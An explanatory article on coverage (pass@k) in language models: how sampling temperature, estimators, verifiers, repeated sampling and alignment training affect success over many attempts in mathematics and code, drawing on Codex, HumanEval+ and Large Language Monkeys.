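# Coverage and output diversity in language models: success over many samples in mathematics and code, and how alignment training affects it

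## What coverage measures, and how language models are sampled and trained

Coverage is the share of problems in a set that a language model answers correctly at least once when given many attempts at each. Researchers use it mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily, and they usually call it pass@k, where k is the number of answers per problem. Coverage depends partly on how much a model's answers vary, because repeating the same wrong answer doesn't solve any more problems. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant often makes its answers more alike, so it may also reduce coverage.

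### Drawing answers from a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The decoder can instead pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A complete answer generated this way is called a sample. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a single unlikely token near the start can lead to a quite different solution.

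Temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the top-ranked tokens. The decoder divides each raw score z by T before converting it:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature T = 1, the first token has probability 0.637 and the last 0.019. These probabilities become 0.869 and 0.001 at T = 0.5, and 0.453 and 0.079 at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the decoder picks the last token about once in thirteen draws at T = 2 and almost never at T = 0.5.

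The effect on solving problems is less obvious, because a higher temperature also produces more nonsense. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured it with four open models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, a model always gives the same answer to a question, so its chance of success is either 100% or 0%. For nearly every question, that chance either started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0%, rose to a single peak and then fell.

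No single temperature therefore suits every question, but the practical loss from using one is modest. The best possible mixture of temperatures did about 10% better than each fixed temperature for at least some numbers of samples. Its advantage over a temperature tuned to the number of samples was much smaller.

### Checking the answers

A verifier is whatever decides whether a sample is correct. For programs, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. For formal proofs, it is a proof checker such as Lean. In school mathematics, researchers mostly compare the final number with an answer key, which works for measuring a model but doesn't help someone who doesn't already have the answer. A trained model that scores solutions can be used instead, but it is less reliable.

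*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage from precision, which is how often one can identify the correct samples among those generated. When a proof checker or a good set of tests is available, coverage translates directly into solved problems. Otherwise, it is only an upper limit on the share of problems a user could solve.

Three test sets recur throughout the research:

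- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems told in words.
- MATH also consists of mathematics problems, generally harder than those in GSM8K.
- HumanEval, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced, has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

All three benchmarks are now close to solved. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.5% on GSM8K for its largest model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.2% on MATH and 91.5% on HumanEvalPlus, a stricter version of HumanEval, for an open model of moderate size. Most controlled experiments on coverage use weaker models than these. Their scores are useful for studying the effects of a kind of training, but they are poor evidence of what the best systems can do today.

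### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The base model continues the text it is given and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A fully trained model built on the same kind of base answers in two sentences and stops.

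Several kinds of further training produce that change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs directly, without a second model, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods normally include a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of that stage.

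The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues introduced with Tülu 3. The model draws samples for a problem, a verifier checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. Tülu 3 and the main Olmo 3 models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

None of these stages, in its basic form, optimizes coverage. SFT trains the model to match a given answer, and preference tuning rewards answers that judges like. RLVR rewards the average correctness of samples, whereas coverage is the chance that at least one of many samples is correct.

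### The formula, and two imaginary models

Let pᵢ be the chance that one sample solves problem i. Suppose the samples are independent, meaning that the decoder draws each one afresh and nothing in one affects another. All k samples then fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 minus that. Averaging over N problems gives the coverage to expect:

coverage with k samples = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

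Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the expression inside the brackets. They prefer to call the average a success rate, because "coverage" suggests that a problem is either solved or unsolved after k attempts, while the formula can count it as a fraction. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the average of the pᵢ, which is pass@1, or ordinary accuracy. Nobody knows the pᵢ exactly, so researchers estimate coverage from a limited number of samples using an unbiased estimator.

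A problem with pᵢ = 0 stays unsolved no matter how many samples are drawn. The model eventually solves any other problem, though it may need many samples. Orly and colleagues measure a problem's hardness by the number of samples needed for a 63% chance of success, which is −1/ln(1 − pᵢ). When pᵢ is small, this is close to 1/pᵢ, so a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand samples.

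Suppose two models attempt the same ten problems. Model A always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Model B solves each of the ten with probability 0.3.

| Samples per problem | Coverage of model A | Coverage of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

Model A is clearly more accurate on a single sample, but model B has higher coverage once each model draws two. Model A is the better choice for someone who will see one answer and cannot check it, while model B is better for someone with a verifier and the budget for ten samples.

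Two models with equal single-sample accuracy can still differ in coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that solves half the problems every time. Both score 50% with one sample, but only the first improves with more samples. To account for reliability, the paper also proposes measuring the fraction of problems on which at least a chosen share of samples is correct. If that share is one half, model A in the table is credited with its five problems and model B with none.

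Accuracy and coverage can diverge in real systems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares versions of the software around a model, running each 128 times on 300 question-answering tasks. Accuracy and coverage broadly rose and fell together, but the most accurate version did not have the highest coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results over the whole range from 1 to 256 samples, because accuracy and coverage with many samples can move in opposite directions.

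### Where diversity comes in

With independent samples, coverage depends only on k and the pᵢ. The formula has no term for output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or method. A model that can solve an equation in five ways has the same coverage as one that can solve it in only one way, if their total chances of producing a correct sample are equal. Variety among wrong answers doesn't affect coverage either, unless it produces some correct answers.

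The effect of lost variety on coverage therefore depends on which problems lose it. Suppose a model gets a hundred samples per problem and solves one of the ten problems 30% of the time. It is almost certain to solve that problem at least once, so a new method or a rise to 90% would barely increase coverage. Suppose it solves another problem 5% of the time, always by the same unusual method. A hundred samples include that method with probability 0.994. If training raises the first problem to 90% and eliminates the unusual method on the second, accuracy over the ten problems rises by 5.5 percentage points, but coverage falls by almost 10, a loss that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

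Diversity can also change considerably without any visible effect on coverage. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small open model on GSM8K problems, either with a common form of RLVR or by fine-tuning it on the shortest of its own correct answers. In all three repetitions, RLVR lowered all three measures of diversity, while fine-tuning raised them. Among correct answers alone, wording was about 15% less varied after RLVR.

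Accuracy also differed, at 63.4% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 57.1% for the fine-tuned model. But their coverage was nearly the same, at 91.4% and 91.0% with eight samples and 96.9% and 97.2% with 32. The extra accuracy evidently came mostly from problems that a few samples would have solved anyway. The test used 100 problems and one very small model, so it could have missed a difference in coverage of two or three points. The argument behind it is arithmetic, however, and does not depend on the experiment. Training can reduce a model's diversity without reducing its coverage, so neither can be inferred from the other.

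All this assumes independent samples. If the decoder draws several samples together and makes them differ from each other, variety can help, because a second sample is then less likely to repeat the failure of the first. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests such a method on models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On 61 GSM8K problems that ordinary sampling had never solved, the method found a correct answer within ten samples for 54%. On problems where a single ordinary sample succeeded more than 35% of the time, the gain in coverage was zero to three decimal places. Part of the 54% is probably luck, since a fresh round of ordinary sampling would also have solved a few of those 61, but the gain came on problems where coverage still had room to rise.

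### Why success over many samples matters

The simplest reason coverage matters is that a verifier can discard incorrect samples. A mathematician with a proof checker can sample a thousand attempted proofs from a model and keep the one that passes, losing only the computing time spent on the other 999.

Training depends on coverage too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the difference between samples that succeed and samples that fail on the same problem. Lambert explains that the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and that many developers train only on problems the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If an earlier stage of training has left the model unable to solve a problem in any sample, RLVR has no success to reinforce.

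A single attempt can also understate what a model can do. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a very small model by current standards, on 128 problems from MATH. Its coverage was 0.27% with one sample per problem and 57% with 10,000. Some papers, including *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), treat coverage as the main measure of a model's capacity to reason.

Dragoi and colleagues object that coverage rewards guessing when the number of samples is large enough. On one set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 possible values, an open model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples per problem. The answers in MATH are more varied, but 10,000 attempts still leave room for lucky guesses, so the 57% should not be read as the share of problems the model understood. Formal proofs are much safer evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce a complete valid proof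 by chance.

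## Codex on HumanEval: estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

Researchers began counting success over many attempts when they started to judge generated programs by running them. Most earlier work compared a program's text with a reference solution, which penalizes correct programs that are written differently. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the programs worked. Its system translated pseudocode into C++ line by line, for programs averaging about 15 lines. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of programs for which the system found a version that passed all the tests within B trials. The system's first choice worked for about a quarter of the programs, and with 100 trials it succeeded on 44.7%.

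The system kept up to 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations in order of decreasing probability, so its trials were not independent samples and it never tested the same program twice. In one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs contained at least one line with no correct candidate, so the system could have solved at most 55.2% even with unlimited trials. A follow-up, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), also counted the problems solved within B attempts.

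Two years after SPoC, researchers at OpenAI kept the limit on attempts but replaced the search with random sampling. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* credits Kulal and colleagues with the pass@k metric, although the name does not appear in their 2019 paper.

Their model, Codex, was a GPT language model that they trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. The largest version had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They tested it on HumanEval, whose problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. One easy problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and a single sample from the largest Codex solved it with probability 0.9.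 A harder one asks for a function that undoes a given scrambling of letters, which a single sample solved with probability 0.005.

### Counting the subsets that contain a correct sample

The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and record whether any is correct. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1. The OpenAI researchers instead drew n = 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

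Suppose that c of the n samples for a problem are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, where C(n, k) is the usual binomial coefficient. The number of choices that contain no correct sample is C(n − c, k), since all k must come from the n − c failures. The share of choices with at least one correct sample is therefore:

estimated coverage on one problem = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

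If there are fewer than k failures, every choice of k samples includes a success, so the estimate is 1. Averaging the estimates over the problems gives the estimate for the whole test set.

If two of ten samples are correct and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any k of the n samples, picked without looking at the results, are independent, so they include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's true success rate on the problem. The estimator averages over all such groups of k. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation does not change the expected value of an average.

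A tempting shortcut is to put the measured success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example, that gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. The shortcut amounts to drawing five of the ten samples with replacement, so some draws repeat a failure already drawn. One example can't show which estimate is better. If the true rate happens to be 0.2, then 0.67 is exactly right. The bias appears only across all the results that ten samples might have given:

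| Correct samples out of 10 | Chance of this result if p = 0.2 | Subset estimator, k = 5 | Shortcut, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | about 1 | 0.97 or more |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The shortcut is eight points too low on average because (1 − p)^k rises more steeply as p falls. Underestimating p therefore raises the estimated failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The OpenAI researchers found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k, so drawing more samples can by itself make a model look better. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the bias in simulations, and used the subset estimator throughout their work.

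### What the Codex models solved

With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval. With 100 samples it solved 70.2%, or 72.3% according to a table in the same paper. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none with one sample. Although dated, these results showed that a model could solve many more problems than it did in a single attempt. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 36.3% with 100 samples, more than the model 40 times its size solved with one.

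Rare successes account for part of the difference. On the unscrambling problem, one sample succeeds with probability 0.005, so the problem adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

The researchers also fine-tuned Codex on standalone functions with correct implementations, which are closer to HumanEval's problems than most code on GitHub. The largest of these Codex-S models solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100. Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S gained 6.5 percentage points over Codex on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. Further supervised training can therefore raise both accuracy and coverage, at least when its examples closely match the task.

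Reaching 77.5% requires running the tests to find a correct sample. The researchers also tried choosing one of the 100 samples without the tests, by taking the one with the highest average token log-probability under the model. This solved 44.5% of the problems, which is better than choosing at random but misses most of the gain from drawing 100 samples.

However, a few tests per problem can be enough to recover nearly all the available coverage. In APPS, which includes many programming-contest problems, each problem statement comes with three example inputs and outputs. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per problem from Codex and discarded those that failed the examples. A single sample from the remainder solved 22.8% of the introductory problems, compared with 4.1% without the filter. At least one of the 1,000 samples was fully correct for 25.0% of these problems.

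### Why the best temperature depends on k

The OpenAI researchers measured pass@k at several temperatures and found that the best temperature rose with the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They reasoned that a higher temperature makes the samples more diverse, which helps because pass@k requires only one of them to be correct.

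Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature a model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. At a high temperature, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second 3% of the time. Average accuracy falls from 45% to 31.5%, but coverage with 100 samples rises from 50% to almost 98%, because the model is still almost certain to solve the first problem at least once and now has about a 95% chance of solving the second.

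The Codex result is early evidence that variety helps coverage, but it is indirect because the researchers changed the temperature and did not measure how much the samples differed. Since coverage rose, the extra variety must have included correct answers that the model rarely gave at low temperature.

Codex-S did best at temperature 0 for pass@1 and temperature 1 for pass@100, and for every k above one its best temperature was slightly higher than Codex's. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning had narrowed the range of programs the model was likely to write, and that a higher temperature compensated for this. If so, comparing the two models at a single temperature would put one of them at a disadvantage.

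The best temperature varies among other models as well. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) drew 200 samples per HumanEval problem at each of four temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 for most of the 26 models they studied. The best temperature for pass@1 was nearly always 0.2. For pass@100 it was usually 0.8, though several weaker models did better at 0.6. For pass@10 it ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 on the original tests.

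A fair comparison therefore tunes the temperature separately for each model and each k, preferably on problems outside the test set, because picking the highest of several noisy scores slightly inflates the result. If a study uses the same temperature before and after training, a drop in coverage may partly reflect a poorly chosen temperature for the trained model.

### Too few samples and too few problems

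An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a particular problem. If the true success rate is 0.005, 200 samples contain no successes 37% of the time. The estimator gives 0 for every k in that case, although the true coverage with 100 samples is 39%. With one success in the 200, the estimate for 100 samples would be 50%, and with two it would be 75%. These errors average out only over many problems or many repetitions.

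A model that fails a problem 200 times may still be able to solve it. At the 95% confidence level, 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 78% coverage with 100 samples.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive an exact formula for the estimator's variance on one problem. The error is largest when n = k, because there is only one subset of k samples and the estimate must be 0 or 1. For a success rate of 0.2 and k = 5, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.47 with five samples and 0.29 with ten. The formula requires the true success rate, which is unknown. Using the measured rate instead gives an estimated error of zero whenever all the samples fail or all succeed, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against treating that as certainty.

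More samples can't make up for too few problems. If someone wants to know how a model would do on similar problems in general, the variance of its average score over M problems is:

(variance of true success rates between problems + average sampling variance) / M

Drawing more samples shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 problems with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 different problems gave only 2.5. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a coverage of 70% has a 95% margin of error of up to about seven points in either direction, no matter how many samples are drawn per problem. The margin matters less when comparing two models on the same problems, since both face the same hard problems.

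Milletarì and Kundu applied their method to a model before and after reinforcement learning, using about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by 3.9 to 14.5 points, depending on the setting. With five attempts, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared.

Competition mathematics sets are smaller still, often with only 30 problems. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of average success. The simplest version treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before sampling. After c successes in n tries, the estimated rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), with a credible interval around it. They advise against declaring one model better than another while the models' intervals overlap.

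To test the method, they ranked 11 models on four competitions with 80 trials per problem. On the two competitions where rankings settled most reliably, their method needed an average of 44 and 27 trials to reach the final order, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. But the final order was itself a ranking by average accuracy, which put pass@k at a disadvantage. The result therefore supports their method as a measure of accuracy but doesn't settle how best to measure coverage.

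In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) offer confidence intervals for coverage. They assume that success rates across problems follow a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the mixture to the observed counts. The fitted mixture gives an estimate and an interval for any k. For 20 models, they used five trials on each of 30 competition problems to estimate success over 60 trials. The intervals contained the value computed from 80 trials in every case, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. When n is at least k, they still recommend counting subsets.

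Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n samples per problem generally do not determine coverage beyond k = n, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, sixteen samples can hardly distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand, yet a model with the second rate has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Any forecast of coverage beyond k = n therefore depends on an assumption about how common very low success rates are.

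### Tests that pass wrong programs

All these calculations depend on the verifier being right. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that passed every original test even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order.

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, a stricter version of the benchmark, to catch such errors. For each problem, they had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs, then automatically altered these to produce about 1,000 more. To pass, a program had to give the same outputs as a correct reference solution. By their count, the average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December.

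Nearly all scores fell, by as much as 19.3% in relative terms for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Some rankings also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had been no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher than it on the new ones.

Repeated sampling gives wrong programs more chances to pass the tests. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 2% of its samples pass anyway. With 100 samples, the model gets credit 87% of the time. Lucky guesses in mathematics have the same effect. False passes don't inflate coverage, though, if the model also produces a correct program. StarCoder, a fairly weak model, lost 4.4 points on pass@1 and 8.8 on pass@100 under the stricter tests. The stronger CodeLlama-34B lost 8.9 points on pass@1 and 5.6 on pass@100. In that comparison, weak tests exaggerated coverage more for the model that produced fewer correct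 programs.

Liu and colleagues also selected a smaller set of about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping tests that wrong programs from other models had failed. This set lowered single-answer scores almost as much as the full set did. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 78.0% on the smaller set and to 76.2% on the full set.

Verifiers can also reject correct programs. Some HumanEval descriptions do not state which inputs are valid, so a reasonable program may fail on a case that the description left open. Liu and colleagues added explicit input conditions to 83 of the 164 problems. Other benchmarks also commonly have few tests per problem. MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks, has three tests per task, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) still lists it among its code benchmarks.

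## Up to 10,000 attempts per problem: how coverage grows and when it is useful

The Codex experiments showed how much coverage rises between one sample and 100. Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem and tested more models on a wider range of tasks. Coverage kept rising almost everywhere, and a cheap model with many attempts often solved more problems than an expensive model with one. But the additional correct answers help a user only if some method can identify them, and the usual methods stopped improving with more samples long before coverage did.

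### Five tasks, from school arithmetic to software repair

Two of the five tasks were GSM8K and MATH, with 128 randomly chosen problems from each. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems from MATH written in the formal language Lean, so a proof checker can verify each attempt. CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems with hidden tests. In SWE-bench Lite, the model gets a real GitHub issue, such as a bug report, and must edit the project's code so that its unit tests pass.

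On the first four tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A sample on SWE-bench Lite is an entire working session in which the model uses a software tool to search and edit the code. To limit the expense, the researchers made only 250 attempts per issue there, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

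Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each had one attempt. With enough samples, all three weaker models passed GPT-4o's single-attempt scores.

The researchers then ran 13 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MATH and CodeContests. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% to 7.1%. The eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples for each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. On MATH, however, a very small Pythia model reached 57%. This contrast also fits the suspicion that some of the MATH successes were lucky guesses, since a number is much easier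 to guess than a working program.

Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of k had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in where they started. For example, a small model needed more samples than a large one to reach 20% coverage, but raising coverage from 20% to 40% required multiplying the number of samples by about the same factor for both.

### Five cheap attempts or one expensive one

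Brown and colleagues also compared costs at 2024 prices on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, using the same software tool with each model:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The five cheap attempts solved more issues for less than a third of the money. However, the comparison assumes a perfect choice among the five, because an issue counts as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer with a new bug may have no such tests to help choose among five attempts, a choice that a single attempt doesn't require.

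Whether a smaller or larger model gives higher coverage for the same amount of computation depends on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, estimates that one sample from the larger model takes as much computation as about eight from the smaller on MATH and eleven on CodeContests. When success is rare, coverage is roughly the number of samples times the success rate. For the same computation, the smaller model therefore has higher coverage on hard MATH problems if its success rate is more than about an eighth of the larger model's.

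Budget size also matters. Iyengar tested the rule of always using the strongest model, with a simulated verifier. On MATH, the rule did about 12 percentage points worse than the best choice in hindsight, largely because the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from the larger model. On CodeContests, it did only about one point worse.

Splitting the budget between two models has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing the two would add five points if their failures were unrelated, but it added 1.6.

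### Why average failure falls slowly

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their curves:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here c is coverage with k samples, and a and b are negative numbers fitted separately for each model and task. The formula makes −log c proportional to a power of k. When coverage is close to 1, −log c nearly equals 1 − c, so the share of unsolved problems also falls approximately as a power of k. The fit was poor in some cases, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH.

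A power law is surprising here because the chance of failure on any one problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. A problem with p = 0.1 stays unsolved 35% of the time after ten samples and 0.003% of the time after 100.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. The simplest example has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average failure is then an easy integral:

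average failure after k samples = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

The table compares this with a set of problems that all have a success rate of 50%. Both sets have the same single-sample accuracy.

| Samples per problem | Failure if every success rate is 50% | Average failure if success rates are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

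In the evenly spread set, each problem's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially with the number of samples. The easy problems are solved quickly, so the average failure rate soon depends almost entirely on the hardest ones. After 99 samples, problems with success rates below 5% account for more than 99% of the average failure rate, although they make up only a twentieth of the set.

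In general, how fast average failure falls depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of success rates is about C·p^(β−1), for some positive numbers C and β. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for large k, average failure is then about C·Γ(β)·k^(−β), where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if failure follows a power law, the success rates near zero must have this distribution. The even spread is the case β = 1. With a smaller β, more problems are very hard and failure falls more slowly. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many samples when β = 1, four times as many when β = 0.5, and about ten times as many when β = 0.3.

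The Pythia results on MATH supported the explanation. Failure on each problem fell exponentially while the average followed a power law. The exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from the spread of success rates closely matched the one they fitted to the coverage curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, estimating it from the spread of success rates gave about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly.

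Coverage can also grow in other ways. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a case where problems with very low success rates are so rare that the failure rate falls faster than any power law. If the model has no chance at all on some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The coverage of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, was 79.0% with eight attempts and 79.2% with 16. They warn that this doesn't show that the remaining issues are impossible.

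Average accuracy therefore predicts coverage poorly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Iyengar finds that the measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost always fails on 44 of the 128 problems.

The exponent therefore depends on the choice of problems as much as on the model. Adding very hard problems to a benchmark could change the curve even if the model stayed the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results with a tidy pattern.

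Pretraining also shifts the coverage curve. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training on GSM8K. They modelled −log of coverage as a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of the computation used for pretraining. With one sample per problem, the constant was well above zero, so the fitted curve levelled off however much computation was used. With about 100 samples or more, the constant was close to zero. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one sample to 0.375 with 10,000, so ten times as much pretraining computation cut the shrinking term by about 24% with one sample and 58% with 10,000. These fits cover a single family of old models and may not apply to current ones.

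The same arithmetic applies to unwanted outputs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that outputs a model seldom produces in a single attempt can become likely over many attempts.

### Having a correct answer and finding it

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried three ways to choose one answer per problem without the answer key: taking the most common final answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the highest accuracy from these methods rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, so nearly all the extra correct answers were of no use to someone without the key.

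Majority voting fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples adds to coverage but never wins a vote. Voting works when the correct answer is the model's most common one, which is how it can improve results for a stronger model such as Olmo 3.

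A reward model can in principle pick out a rare correct answer. But drawing more samples also raises the chance that some wrong answer gets an exceptionally high score. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, the success rate of picking the top-scoring answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. If the reward model is unreliable at those scores, more samples won't fix the problem.

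Despite the poor results, a good enough judge might have been able to recognize the correct samples by their reasoning, at least on easy mathematics. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions that reached the expected answer, and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. They also found one problem with a wrong answer key, which was the only GSM8K problem where the 70-billion-parameter Llama never gave the listed answer in 10,000 attempts.

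Newer selectors recover much more of the available coverage. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write eight candidate patches. Model-based critics rejected some of them, and a second procedure compared the rest in pairs. Neither step used the hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and the selected patch solved 76.4%. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 79.0%. With three comparisons for each pair of patches, the whole procedure cost about $1.10 per issue. For 89% of the issues it failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could not have solved them.

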